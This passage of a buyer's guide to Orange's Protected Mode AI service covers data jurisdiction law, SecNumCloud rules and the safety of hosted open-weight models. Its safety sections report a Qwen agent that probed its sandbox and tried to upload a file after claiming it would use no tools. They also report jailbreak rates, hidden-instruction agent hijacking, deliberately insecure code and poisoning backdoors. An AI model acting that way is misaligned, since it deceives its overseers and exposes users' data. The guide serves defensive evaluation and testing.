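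Customers should ask whether Orange has arranged separate support for Protected Mode. If not, they could ask Orange to restrict support to staff in France, get their approval before anyone opens a conversation, and send them the access records. A customer's employees can also cause the same problem by pasting part of a contract into a support ticket.

The separation between the two modes keeps an agent in Open Mode from reading a conversation in Protected Mode, but it does little to prevent deliberate copying. An employee who prefers Claude's summaries can still upload the same contract again in Open Mode. In the Main Space, administrators could see each user's consumption, so they could tell that a lawyer had used outside models heavily but not what the lawyer had sent. In the Sovereign Space, the customer's data protection officer could read the conversations. The company should find out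 who can read them now and tell its staff.

A company can check several of these routes before it uploads real documents. It could upload a fake contract naming an invented supplier to Protected Mode, then have an employee try the search, connectors and agents it plans to allow. IT staff could then search the connected software's logs for the supplier's name and ask Orange for a list of every stored copy and everyone who opened one. If Orange can't provide that list in this test, it probably couldn't after a real leak either.

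## Who can demand the data, and what SecNumCloud would add

If Orange stores a supplier contract in France, foreign police can't seize the server, but a foreign court may still be able to order a company under its jurisdiction to retrieve the contract and hand it over. Lawyers call laws that allow such orders extraterritorial. So the server's location matters less than which company holds the data and which states can give that company orders.

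Orange holds the data in Protected Mode. For Claude in Open Mode, Google has held it, and Google must answer American orders wherever it keeps the data. Moving a contract from Open Mode to Protected Mode removes most of this exposure, but perhaps not all, because Orange also does business in the US. SecNumCloud would add limits on foreign ownership, rules for staff and suppliers, and an outside inspection.

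### What US law can reach

Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018, while Microsoft was arguing in court that an American warrant for a customer's emails didn't cover those stored in Ireland. The act requires a provider to hand over customer data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever in the world it stores the data.

Control is the broadest of the three terms. A company controls data that it has a legal right to obtain, and some American courts also count data that it can obtain in practice. If an engineer at Google's headquarters in California can retrieve a file from Belgium, Google will struggle to argue that it doesn't control the file.

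Even under the act, US investigators generally need a judge's warrant to read the content of a customer's files in a European data centre. The warrant must be based on evidence that links the files to a crime. The company must also be within the reach of US courts, and it can ask the court to cancel or narrow the order.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets US intelligence agencies target people who are neither American nor in the US, and compel communications and cloud providers to help. A special court approves the general procedures each year, but no judge approves the individual targets. A French purchasing manager could become a target if the agencies expected her messages to contain foreign intelligence, and her employer would probably never find out.

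Section 702 has no wording like the CLOUD Act's on data stored abroad, so it is less clear whether it reaches data in a European data centre. In April 2024, Congress widened the range of companies Section 702 covers but renewed it for only two years. A lawyer assessing this risk would need to check the text now in force.

### What European law forbids

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the transfer of personal data outside the European Economic Area. This includes details such as the names and phone numbers in a supplier contract. A company may transfer such data if the European Commission has decided that the destination country protects personal data adequately, or if the company uses safeguards such as the Commission's standard contractual clauses.

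Switzerland has had the Commission's approval since 2000. The US approval dates from 2023 and covers only companies that join the Data Privacy Framework. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged it before the EU's General Court, lost in September 2025 and appealed. The EU's highest court struck down both earlier arrangements with the US, so a company would be unwise to treat this one as permanent.

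Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a court order from outside the EU can't by itself justify handing over personal data. The order must be based on an international agreement, such as a treaty on cooperation in criminal investigations, or the company must find another ground for the transfer in the GDPR.

Prices and delivery terms usually aren't personal data, so the GDPR doesn't protect them. The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to guard non-personal data against foreign government access that would break EU or national law. France's 1968 "blocking statute" forbids giving foreign authorities commercial or technical documents as evidence outside treaty channels. An individual who breaks it risks six months in prison and a fine of 18,000 euros.

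None of these laws can cancel an American order. In 1987, in a case about the French aircraft maker Aérospatiale, the US Supreme Court held that the blocking statute did not stop an American court from ordering disclosure. The provider can cite European law in court and risks a penalty in Europe if it complies, but it may still decide that defying the American judge would be worse.

### How the laws apply to each mode

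Suppose an American prosecutor wants a supplier contract that an employee has given to an OpenAI model in Protected Mode. An order to OpenAI wouldn't produce the contract, because OpenAI doesn't have it. A developer doesn't receive data just because someone else uses its model weights.

The same is true of Alibaba if the employee chooses Qwen. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese organisations to assist the state's intelligence work, but Alibaba can't hand over a contract it never received.

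A developer could still receive data if, for example, Orange sent it error reports containing customers' questions. An order to Google could also succeed if Google still ran the Portal page and kept a copy of the contract there.

If the employee picks Claude in Open Mode instead, the CLOUD Act covers any data Google holds, even on its machines in Belgium. Keeping the data there avoids a transfer outside the EU under the GDPR, at least until Google obeys a foreign order, but Google still controls the data. Moving it to Switzerland wouldn't change that unless a company beyond the reach of US courts ran the machines.

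Deleting the data protects it better here than controlling where it is held. If Google erases the contract as soon as Claude has answered, it will have no copy to hand over when a warrant arrives the next week. Deletion wouldn't prevent surveillance of future requests, and Orange may still have a copy in the employee's conversation history.

French hosting also leaves the French authorities able to demand the contract. A judge investigating fraud can order Orange to produce it, and neither Protected Mode nor SecNumCloud is designed to prevent that. Since August 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has allowed authorities in almost all other EU countries to send such orders directly to many online service providers.

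### Whether Orange's American business exposes it

Orange Business serves companies in the US through an American subsidiary. A US court can order the subsidiary to hand over data it controls, but a subsidiary that sells network services wouldn't normally control conversations stored in France. It would if its staff had administrator access to Live Intelligence, perhaps to provide support overnight in Europe. Customers should ask Orange whether anyone in the US has such access.

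A prosecutor could also try to demand the data from the French parent company directly. The US Justice Department said in a 2019 white paper that the CLOUD Act had not extended American courts' power over foreign companies. Whether a court has that power depends on how much business the company does in the US and what kind, so nobody can rule it out for Orange.

Canadian authorities demanded data stored in France by OVHcloud, a French cloud company with a Canadian subsidiary. According to a document from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, complying would have broken the blocking statute, and refusing would have exposed the company to penalties in Canada. The French economy ministry pointed to a procedure for transferring such data under French supervision, but Canada wanted it without prior French review.

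A Canadian case suggests that a French company with servers in France can still be at risk from foreign courts, though it can't settle what an American court would do with Orange. But Orange is much less exposed than Google. An American prosecutor would probably find it easier to ask the French authorities for help than to argue about jurisdiction and then about the blocking statute.

### What SecNumCloud requires

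ANSSI wrote version 3.2 of its SecNumCloud requirements, the current one, mainly to add protection against non-European law. *Prestataires de services d'informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022) builds on ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and goes well beyond it. Wimi (2026), a French software company that holds the SecNumCloud qualification, counts more than 360 requirements.

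These are the ones that bear most directly on Live Intelligence.

| Subject | What the provider must do | What would change for a customer |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Store and process data in the EU, and administer the service from there | Little for documents, which Orange already promises to keep in France, but the rule also covers technical logs and user identities |
| Staff | Check the backgrounds of everyone involved, more strictly for administrators who could disable the logs | An outside assessor would have examined the procedure |
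| Support | Get the customer's explicit consent before support staff open its data | A support worker in Mauritius could not open a contract on Orange's authority alone |
| Testing | Have independent specialists try to break in and, for a software service, audit the code of its security functions | Someone other than Orange would have tested the Portal |
| Suppliers | Give non-European suppliers no technical means of obtaining the data | Google could not host any part of the service where it could read the contract |
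| End of contract | Give 21 days' notice before erasing the data, and state a deadline for erasure in the contract | Orange's "reasonable time" would become a fixed period |

SecNumCloud allows support from outside the EU. If the support worker needs to open customer data, a vetted person must supervise the session live and be able to block actions. The location rule is looser than Orange's promise to host in France, since servers in Poland would meet it.

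In addition to these controls, the provider must have its registered office, central administration and main establishment in the EU. No single shareholder based outside the EU may hold more than 24% of its capital or votes, directly or indirectly, and all such shareholders together may hold no more than 39%. A cloud company with American shareholders at 20%, 12% and 5% would meet both limits, with a total of 37%. If the smallest shareholder raised its stake to 8%, the total would be 40% and the company would exceed the combined limit.

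For a listed company such as Orange, only holdings large enough to require a public declaration count. Non-European shareholders also cannot have a contractual veto or the right to appoint most of the board. A French subsidiary of Google or Microsoft could not meet these limits, so both companies supply their technology to French-owned operators instead.

SecNumCloud qualification still doesn't make access impossible. ANSSI warns that its requirements give no strong technical guarantee against the provider itself reading the data, and advises customers who want one to encrypt the data with keys they control. That works for stored files but works badly for an AI assistant, because a model can't normally summarise an encrypted contract.

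The ownership limits also apply only to who owns the provider, so they don't settle whether the provider's own business abroad exposes it to foreign law. A qualified provider must list the remaining risks from non-European laws and give customers that assessment if they ask. For Orange, the assessment ought to discuss its American subsidiary. Protected Mode customers can request the same analysis, but SecNumCloud wouldn't require Orange to supply it.

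### Why Orange's qualifications don't cover Protected Mode

Orange Business has two qualified cloud offers. Cloud Avenue SecNum, qualified in July 2025, runs in Grenoble and offers shared or dedicated machines. In October 2026, Orange announced the qualification of Cloud Avenue SecNum Dynamic, which gives each customer physically separate machines and can run an application at two sites at once, so the application keeps running if one site is lost.

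Constantin places the newer offer in Normandy. Le Monde Informatique's *Orange muscle son offre SecNumCloud* names the two sites as Val-de-Reuil, in Normandy, and Chartres, just outside it. ABC Bourse's *Orange Business obtient une seconde qualification SecNumCloud et élargit sa gamme* (2026), based on Orange's announcement, reports that the offer also includes servers with graphics processors for training and running AI models.

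Protected Mode had no SecNumCloud qualification at launch. It runs partly on Cloud Avenue, but only that platform's two SecNum variants qualify. Orange Business' *What's the scope of this Security Visa?* limits the first qualification to one infrastructure service in the company's Grenoble data centre. Live Intelligence may run in Grenoble too, but sharing a building with a qualified service doesn't make a platform qualified.

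ANSSI qualifies a named service, not a company. Under its rules, a qualified provider may sell other services but can't claim the qualification for them. For example, ANSSI's decision on Cloud Temple, another French host, excludes managed services that Cloud Temple may sell alongside its qualified infrastructure, even to the same customer (ANSSI, 2025).

Protected Mode wouldn't become qualified if Orange moved it onto Cloud Avenue SecNum, either. An infrastructure qualification covers the buildings, the machines, the network and the software that divides the machines among customers. It doesn't cover the login system, the agents or the Portal where the employee attaches the contract. A flaw in the Portal could expose one customer's contract to another even if the servers it runs on met every requirement.

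The move would still bring real protection. Orange already hosts Live Collaboration, its suite of email, video calls and shared documents, on Cloud Avenue SecNum. Orange Business tells customers that the suite's data are "shielded from extraterritorial legislation". In the public description of Protected Mode, Orange promises to host the service in France and operate it itself, but claims less about foreign law.

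Orange could also seek a qualification for the Live Intelligence software. Wimi obtained one for its collaboration suite in May 2026, so software services can qualify. Orange hasn't ruled this out, but it has announced no date.

### Who must use a qualified service

SecNumCloud is now a legal requirement for much of the French state when it entrusts particularly sensitive data to a private cloud provider. The requirement comes from Article 31 of the SREN law, a 2024 law on digital security and regulation, and covers state administrations, certain public operators and some public interest groups. Data falls under the article if it is legally secret or necessary for the state's essential tasks, and if its exposure would threaten public order, public safety, health, lives or intellectual property.

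A decree in force since 17 April 2026 put the article into practice. Digital Policy Alert's *France* (2026) lists the six public interest groups named in the decree, including the digital health agency and the national registration system for social housing. The provider must hold the French qualification or an equivalent European certification. *La norme de sécurité SecNumCloud 3.2 devient obligatoire pour les données* (Boero, 2026), published on the French technology site Clubic, reports that an order of 12 August approved version 3.2 of SecNumCloud as the applicable requirements, making a demanding recommendation legally binding.

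Projects already under way with a non-compliant provider can get a temporary exemption. The state can grant it for a year at a time until a compliant French offer exists, after which it lasts up to 18 months. A ministry that wants to start putting particularly sensitive files into Protected Mode today shouldn't count on this exemption.

The French government also considers it essential that administrations use SecNumCloud offers for particularly sensitive data on commercial clouds, a policy that dates from a 2021 circular. It said so in December 2025 in reply to a question from Latombe, the politician who challenged the EU's data agreement with the US, published in the Assemblée nationale's *Application de la doctrine Cloud au centre de l'État*. A February 2026 circular repeats the requirement for public purchasing and expressly includes health data, according to the legal publisher Mondaq.

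Article 31 does not name local authorities. The Senate rewrote a bill on public digital contracts so that it would extend the article's duties to them, according to an Assemblée nationale document. A town hall should check whether the bill has become law before it signs a contract.

Private companies have no general duty to use a qualified service. A government contract may require a defence supplier to use one, and separate rules on health data also bind private hosts. AP-HP (2026), the Paris public hospital group, summarises a March 2026 decree that details hosts' duties to store health data within the European Economic Area and to tell customers how they handle the risk of access by non-EU states. French hosting would satisfy the location rule, but a host also needs a health data certification called HDS. A clinic would need to check whether Orange's certification covers Protected Mode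 and whether the contract allows health data, which earlier terms barred.

### Whether French hosting and a contract are enough

An ordinary company has a fairly good case for choosing French hosting without SecNumCloud. Orange is a French company, and ANSSI has qualified two of its other services, so foreign ownership is unlikely to be an obstacle. Few supplier contracts would interest an American prosecutor. Even at Microsoft, which is far more exposed to American demands for data, the legal affairs director in France, Anton Carniaux, told a French Senate inquiry in June 2025 that the company had never handed over data from its French public sector customers in response to such a demand.

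SecNumCloud qualification can take years, and major changes to a qualified service require a new independent review. If Orange needed such a review for important changes to its model servers, customers might wait longer for new models.

In the better-known part of his testimony, Carniaux said under oath that he couldn't guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to American authorities without France's agreement. According to a report by the French Sénat, the same inquiry persuaded senators that foreign authorities might intercept public data held in the cloud. Carniaux's statement that a handover had never happened is also less reassuring for intelligence requests, because companies often have to keep them secret.

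Critics of relying on contracts also point to risks that have little to do with America. A contract lets the customer make a claim against Orange after a leak but doesn't prevent one, and the customer can't check for itself how Orange separates customers or supervises administrators. Sellers also use the word "sovereign" freely. Belfiore (2026), in *Non, la "souveraineté" vendue par Microsoft et Mistral n'est pas reconnue*, reported in July that a joint offer from Microsoft and Mistral carried the label without meeting ANSSI's definition, even though Mistral is French.

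The two sides are partly worried about different things. If a company mainly fears American court orders, it gets most of the benefit by moving its work from a US host to Orange, even without a SecNumCloud qualification. The move helps much less against a careless administrator or an undisclosed supplier, because the company must still rely on Orange's own assurances. Companies with those worries would value SecNumCloud mainly for its inspection.

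A customer can get some assurance without waiting for Protected Mode to be qualified. ANSSI recommends that anyone using an unqualified service ask the provider for a document listing every SecNumCloud requirement it doesn't meet. Orange should be able to produce one for Protected Mode, since it has been through the qualification process twice. It would be reassuring if the list were short and only paperwork was missing, but a gap in support access or in the separation of customers would be a good reason to keep sensitive contracts out of the service.

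### Qualified alternatives in late 2026

Companies that need a qualified service have more options than a year ago, but most of these options provide machines rather than a ready-made AI assistant.

| Service | Operator | Status | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Avenue SecNum | Orange Business | Qualified, July 2025 | Infrastructure in Grenoble |
| Cloud Avenue SecNum Dynamic | Orange Business | Qualified, announced October 2026 | Dedicated infrastructure with AI servers |
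| PREMI3NS | S3NS, a Thales subsidiary | Qualified, December 2025 | Infrastructure and development platform using Google Cloud technology |
| Bleu | Joint venture of Orange and Capgemini | On general sale, October 2026; qualification unconfirmed | Microsoft cloud services |
| OUTSCALE | Dassault Systèmes | Qualified | Public cloud |
| SNC Cloud Platform | OVHcloud | Qualified, announced September 2026 | Public cloud |
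| Numspot | Numspot | Qualified, reported September 2026 | Infrastructure |
| Dedicated Secure Cloud | Free Pro | Qualified, reported December 2026 | Private cloud |

OUTSCALE was the first cloud to qualify under SecNumCloud 3.2, according to Dassault Systèmes' *OUTSCALE, the first Cloud qualified with SecNumCloud 3.2*. It may be the closest substitute for Protected Mode, since Dassault has also agreed to offer Mistral's assistant there. A buyer would need to check that the qualification covers the assistant as well as the cloud it runs on. OVHcloud (2026) announced on 1 September that its public cloud had qualified. LeMagIT reported Numspot's qualification in *SecNumCloud : le cloud public d'OVHcloud et l'IaaS de Numspot obtiennent la qualification* (2026), and Ducellier (2026) reported Free Pro's on 1 December in *Le cloud privé de Free Pro obtient la qualification SecNumCloud 3.2*.

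A company that wants to stay with Orange could run an open-weight model itself on Cloud Avenue SecNum. It would rent a server with suitable graphics processors, copy the weights onto it, and install software to run the model and a chat page for employees. SecNum Dynamic is the safer choice because Orange advertises AI servers there. gpt-oss-120b fits on one graphics processor, so a legal department of twenty people could start with one.

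The company would then have to do much of what Orange does in Live Intelligence, including installing security updates, controlling who can log in, connecting its documents and replacing the model when a better one appears. Orange's qualification would cover only the rented machines, and a mistake in the company's own chat page could still expose a contract. This may be worth the effort for a firm with a capable IT team and a few very sensitive uses, but a firm without such a team could be less secure than in Protected Mode.

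S3NS and Bleu offer services that are more finished, but their status differs. ANSSI's *Décision de qualification d'un service* (2025) qualifies the S3NS cloud for three years from 17 December 2025 and states that the service protects against non-European law. Thales, a French defence and technology group, controls the operator, while Google supplies the technology. Ordinary Google Cloud customers can use Claude, but S3NS may not offer it, and ANSSI's decision may not cover every AI service on the platform.

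Bleu went on general sale in October 2026 with several dozen services and planned to have about a hundred by the end of the year, according to Clapaud's *Le cloud Bleu est là* (LeMagIT, 2026). It is less clear whether Bleu has its SecNumCloud qualification. ActuIA's *Orange Business obtains SecNumCloud security visa for its Cloud Avenue SecNum offering* expected it in the first half of 2026, but LeMagIT's *Cloud de confiance : Snowflake se rapproche de Bleu et d'Orange Business* (October 2026) still referred to a "future" trusted cloud in connection with Bleu. This only hints that Bleu was not yet qualified, and ANSSI may have decided since. A public body with particularly sensitive data should ask Bleu for the signed decision and check which services it names before moving anything there.

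## How to check the safety of the models Orange hosts

Running a model in France keeps a supplier contract away from the model's developer, but it doesn't change what the model learned in training. The model might leave out a politically awkward fact, help with a harmful request, write insecure code, or obey an instruction the supplier hid in the contract. Models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral can do most of these things too.

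Published tests show a company what to look for, but Orange hasn't named the versions of the models in Protected Mode, so the company can't use those tests to determine whether the models are safe.

### The Qwen model that tried to upload a file

Three weeks before Orange launched Protected Mode, the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model from August 2026, had tried during a test to upload a file to an Alibaba storage address in Beijing. The report, *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, seemed to confirm the fear that Chinese models send data to China.

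*Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cohere was running the model as an agent on a Microsoft benchmark, where the task was to write a rule that detects malicious downloads. The model instead listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had, read the network settings and tried to upload a short test string. Just before this, it had written in its reasoning text that it would not use any tools. The upload failed because Cohere's test environment had no outside connection.

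Cohere saw this in fewer than one call in 100,000, and the model wrote a correct rule when Cohere reran the task. But at that rate, a service handling 10 million agent steps a week could have up to 100 such attempts.

Cohere couldn't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. If Alibaba trained the model to store files on Alibaba's cloud, the behaviour might occasionally resurface. *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (Cornelißen, 2026) collects several objections to Cohere's evidence. Cohere sells models to governments and gains if they distrust Chinese ones. It published only one record of the incident, which ends before the result of the upload, and nobody has run the same test on gpt-oss or another model.

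The security company Check Point then replayed the moment of the attempted upload 64 times, as it reports in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). The destinations varied, according to Wes's *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (2026). That fits a leftover habit somewhat better than a planted command, which would more likely name the same address each time.

For a Protected Mode customer, the cause matters less than what the model can access. A chat without tools can't upload anything, but an agent that can run commands and use the internet could. Orange can prevent such uploads by allowing only the connections a task needs.

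Orange should also block 169.254.169.254, an internal address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. When Cohere had the model complete the start of its own command hundreds of times, the model tried that address in 23% to 36% of cases. Orange should also log blocked attempts, since Cohere noticed the incident only because it had such a log.

### Slanted or missing answers

Blocking the network doesn't change the content of a model's answers. Qwen doesn't acknowledge China's violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong, according to research covered in CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*. In October 2026, Hirundo, which sells tools for removing unwanted behaviour from models, tested one Qwen model on sensitive geopolitical topics. The company found censorship or political bias in nearly nine out of ten answers,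 according to *Qwen Political Bias Persists in Uncensored Models* (Mills, 2026).

Hirundo picked topics likely to provoke such answers, so its figure is of little relevance to a summary of delivery terms. It matters much more if the purchasing department asks for a risk report on a supplier in Taiwan or on forced labour in Xinjiang. An employee unfamiliar with the subject may not notice that something is missing.

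The language of the question can also change the result. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Qwen may behave differently, and the finding doesn't cover French, so a French company should test the models in French and any other language its staff use.

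### Harmful requests and hidden instructions

A jailbreak is one or more messages worded to make a model answer something it would normally refuse. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), a Cisco study, ran automated jailbreaks on eight open-weight models, including Qwen3-32B, gpt-oss-20b, Mistral Large 2 and the smallest general Gemma 3 model. Jailbreaks spread over several messages succeeded 26% to 93% of the time, two to ten times as often as those in a single message.

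Gemma resisted attacks best and Mistral worst, so a model from a French developer isn't necessarily safer. The attack success rate for Qwen3-32B was more than 70 percentage points higher over several messages than in one, so a company that tests only single questions would miss most of this weakness. The results can't be used to rank Orange's line-up, however, because the Gemma model tested had only about a billion weights, which is very small for reviewing contracts, and Mistral Large 2 dates from 2024.

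Hidden instructions are a bigger worry for agents. A supplier could put white text on a white page telling the agent to approve the invoice or email the customer's price list. The employee wouldn't see the text, but the agent would read it. Security researchers call this agent hijacking.

In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American models, including gpt-oss. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, announced that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running on leading American models. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

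A newer Chinese model, GLM-5.2, did much better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested agents that handled emails, calendars and documents in a simulated office. The testers combined four malicious tasks with three places to hide them, and chose the most effective attacks for each model from 31 public ones. None of these attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. When software developed new attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than the other open-weight models tested, but not for as long as the closed American ones.

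The safety of GLM-5.2's answers depended heavily on how requests were worded. It refused most of 30 cybersecurity requests with an obviously malicious purpose, but it never refused in ten tasks that stated no such purpose and involved building a working attack on software. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

Orange's line-up includes neither DeepSeek nor GLM, and the two differ too much for either to stand in for Qwen. In July 2026, F5, a network security company, also found substantial variation among Chinese open-weight models. These results are more useful for designing a test than for predicting how Qwen will perform.

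OpenAI tested whether a user could get its models to print "access granted" against the operator's instructions. The larger gpt-oss model followed the instructions about 78% of the time and the smaller one 64%, compared with 92% for OpenAI's closed o4-mini. If Orange relies on written instructions to limit an assistant, gpt-oss will probably break them more often than a closed model would.

### Insecure code and planted behaviour

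Hirundo also asked Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct, a Qwen model for programming, to write code for different customers. According to Mills, the model was 19% more likely to write vulnerable code for a "US defense contractor" than for a Chinese one. This is a relative difference, so if 20 of 100 programs for the Chinese contractor were vulnerable, about 24 of 100 programs for the American contractor would be.

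The security company CrowdStrike reported a similar pattern in DeepSeek-R1 in November 2025. The model wrote seriously flawed code in 19% of ordinary cases and in 27% of cases where the request mentioned an industrial system in Tibet. This might be a side effect of political training rather than sabotage. Whatever the cause, a company should scan and review the code before using it, and the 19% rate in ordinary cases is a good reason to do so for any model.

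A planted behaviour stays hidden until a particular word or situation triggers it. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned training data or altered copies of a model can turn coding agents against their users, for example by running an attacker's commands. Someone other than the developer can plant such behaviour. In October 2025, Anthropic and British researchers showed that 250 poisoned documents could plant a simple trigger in models with up to 13 billion weights. Anyone who can publish web pages could try this on a developer that trains on those pages.

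Orange can guard against altered copies by downloading weights only from the developer and comparing each file's digital fingerprint with the published one. F5 also recommends scanning the files and avoiding Pickle, a format whose files can run a hidden program when opened. These checks don't reveal behaviour already in the developer's original weights.

### Why Orange built its Wolof models on Qwen

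Besides offering Qwen to customers, Orange made its five Wolof models by further training versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights. The Wolof models replace the Llama-based ones that Orange planned in 2024.

An Orange spokesperson told Constantin (2026) that the company chose Qwen for its Wolof models because it performed best for Orange's language-modelling needs "at the time" (*Orange releases Wolof AI models built on Alibaba's Qwen3, not Llama*). Pulaar, the other language in the original plan, is now part of Orange's voice projects.

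Orange trained the models on public datasets machine-translated into Wolof and used none of its own corporate data. Wolof speakers checked the data, then compared answers from different models without knowing which model each came from. They rated accuracy and naturalness separately, which makes sense because a fluent answer can still be wrong.

This is decent evidence that Qwen3 was a good base for Wolof, but weak evidence about safety, since the spokesperson described no tests for political slant or hidden instructions. Further training in a new language doesn't necessarily remove a slant. Hirundo found that political bias remained in Qwen models even after someone removed their safety training.

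### The argument over using Qwen

People who defend Chinese open-weight models usually argue that how a company runs a model matters more than where it comes from. That point is sound, and Protected Mode is a good example of it. But Datasaur, an AI software vendor, goes too far in concluding that companies can use DeepSeek and Qwen without extra risk from their origin alone. It cites a review by the security company HiddenLayer, which found no country-specific backdoors in DeepSeek-R1. HiddenLayer reviewed a DeepSeek model, not Qwen, and failing to find a hidden trigger doesn't rule one out.

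Cohere argues that a company isn't necessarily safe just because it runs the weights on its own servers, and it wants governments to set rules on where models come from. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick went further when he presented the DeepSeek results, saying that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", according to NIST. OpenAI and Google are also foreign to a French company, so his argument would apply to them too.

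Qwen seems a reasonable choice for summarising ordinary contracts in a chat without tools, but a poor one for reports on Chinese politics. The Cohere incident is a good reason to let Qwen run commands only where Orange blocks outgoing connections. A company that finds no advantage in Qwen can avoid its particular weaknesses by choosing another developer's model in Protected Mode.

### Who watches for misuse

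A developer can't filter requests or close accounts when its model runs on Orange's machines. If an employee uses gpt-oss in Protected Mode to write phishing emails, OpenAI won't know, so Orange or the employer has to detect the misuse.

Orange Business advertises real-time information on agents' performance, usage and costs, along with tools to enforce a company's policies. It also says Orange Cyberdefense audits the platform. A customer might notice from the usage figures that an agent is suddenly making thousands of requests, but wouldn't be able to spot a single phishing email that way.

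Zero Data Retention makes misuse harder to catch. If Orange no longer keeps questions and answers, it has to check requests as they arrive or leave the job to customers. A filter such as gpt-oss-safeguard could check them without storing the text. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* recommends live monitoring, regular attack tests and filters that consider the whole conversation. Customers should ask Orange which of these it runs and who receives the alerts.

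### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act sets separate duties for the developer of a general-purpose model, the company that offers a system built on it, and the organisation that uses the system. Orange Business advertises Live Intelligence as compliant with the act, but customers still have to meet their own duties.

Since August 2025, developers have had to adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of their training data, and prepare technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on their models. Models released under a truly open licence are exempt from the technical documents, unless they are powerful enough to pose what the act calls systemic risk. In that case, the developer must also assess and reduce the risks, protect the model and report serious incidents.

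The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026, but models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This extension covers the first Qwen3 models and Gemma 3, but not the gpt-oss models, which OpenAI released three days after the cut-off.

Because Orange sells Live Intelligence under its own name, it must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. It doesn't take over Alibaba's duties just by hosting Qwen. Under Commission guidelines, a company that retrains a model generally becomes its developer only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Orange's Wolof training probably used far less.

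**Customers.** An employer may not use AI to infer employees' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. For high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, employers will have to arrange human oversight, tell workers about the system and keep its logs for at least six months, which may require an exception to Zero Data Retention. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone them to December 2027. The act has also required staff training since February 2025, but the Commission has proposed weakening that rule, so employers should check the current text.

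Meeting these duties does not certify that a general office assistant is safe. A company that wants to know whether the model will leave a clause out of its contracts still has to test for that.

### A test before approval

The company should begin by asking Orange for:

- the exact version of the model, including any compression or retraining
- the source of the weights and how Orange checked the files
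- the filters and standing instructions that Orange adds
- the outside connections that agents can open
- the results of Orange's own safety tests
- permission to test with jailbreaks and hidden instructions, which might otherwise break the terms of use

Safety tests should use Protected Mode itself, because a copy of the model downloaded from Hugging Face may lack Orange's filters or be compressed differently. CAISI also warns that its own results might differ on another host's service.

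The number of runs the company needs depends on how rare a failure it needs to detect. If a model passes all *n* independent runs, the company can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. That limit is 5% after 60 runs without a failure, and 1% after 300. The company learns much less from running one document 300 times than from running 300 different ones.

No practical test would reliably catch a behaviour as rare as the one Cohere found. If it occurs once in 100,000 runs, a company would have about a 1% chance of seeing it in 1,000 runs, and would need about 300,000 clean runs to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that. Blocking connections protects against such behaviour better than more testing does.

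The numbers below are a starting point for a medium-sized company. A bank or a defence supplier would want more.

| Risk | What to run | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Slanted answers | 60 questions about countries and topics in the company's work, in every language its staff use | The answer contradicts or omits a key fact that reviewers listed beforehand |
| Harmful requests | 60 requests that company rules forbid, each asked directly and again over five messages | The model gives usable help |
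| Hidden instructions | 300 varied documents, emails and calendar entries, given to the agent with its real tools but fake data | The agent does anything the hidden text asks |
| Insecure code | 100 programming tasks, each with two different customer nationalities | A scanner and a reviewer find more serious flaws than in code from the current model, or a clear gap between nationalities |
| Outside connections | 50 agent tasks with a fake contract, while Orange logs the network | The agent reaches an address that isn't on the approved list |

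The company should run the same test on at least one other model from the line-up and hide the models' names from the reviewers, as Orange did for Wolof. It should also hold back some attacks for the final round. Otherwise, Orange or the company may adjust the filters until they stop the known attacks and learn little about whether they stop new ones.

A model that fails a test may still be suitable for some uses. If it slants answers about Taiwan, the company can still approve it for work on delivery terms. If an agent follows even one hidden instruction, a person should approve every payment or outgoing email before the agent acts. If an outside connection succeeds, the problem is more serious, and the company should switch off agents until Orange has closed the route.

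Even a clean result leaves some risk. Suppose an agent reads 2,000 invoices a month and 10 contain hidden instructions. At a failure rate just under 1%, it would obey the instructions in roughly one invoice every ten months. That may be acceptable if the agent only sorts invoices into folders, but probably not if it can pay them.

The company should repeat the whole test when Orange changes the model version, its compression or its filters, and repeat the hidden-instruction part whenever an agent gets a new tool or connector. Qwen's page on Hugging Face already lists Qwen4 models, so a result for Qwen3 could soon be out of date. A smaller test every six months with newly published attacks would be sensible even if Orange changes nothing.

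## How to measure what a company loses without Claude, and what each mode costs

In public tests from late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, scores far above the Mistral and Qwen models that Orange might run in Protected Mode. But programming and science make up half of the score in those tests, so a legal department that mostly summarises contracts may lose much less than the gap suggests. To find out, it can try Claude and the Protected Mode model on about 200 of its own tasks, then compare the staff time lost to weaker answers with the extra price of Claude.

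### The gap in public tests

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests into a score called the Intelligence Index. Office work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for a quarter.

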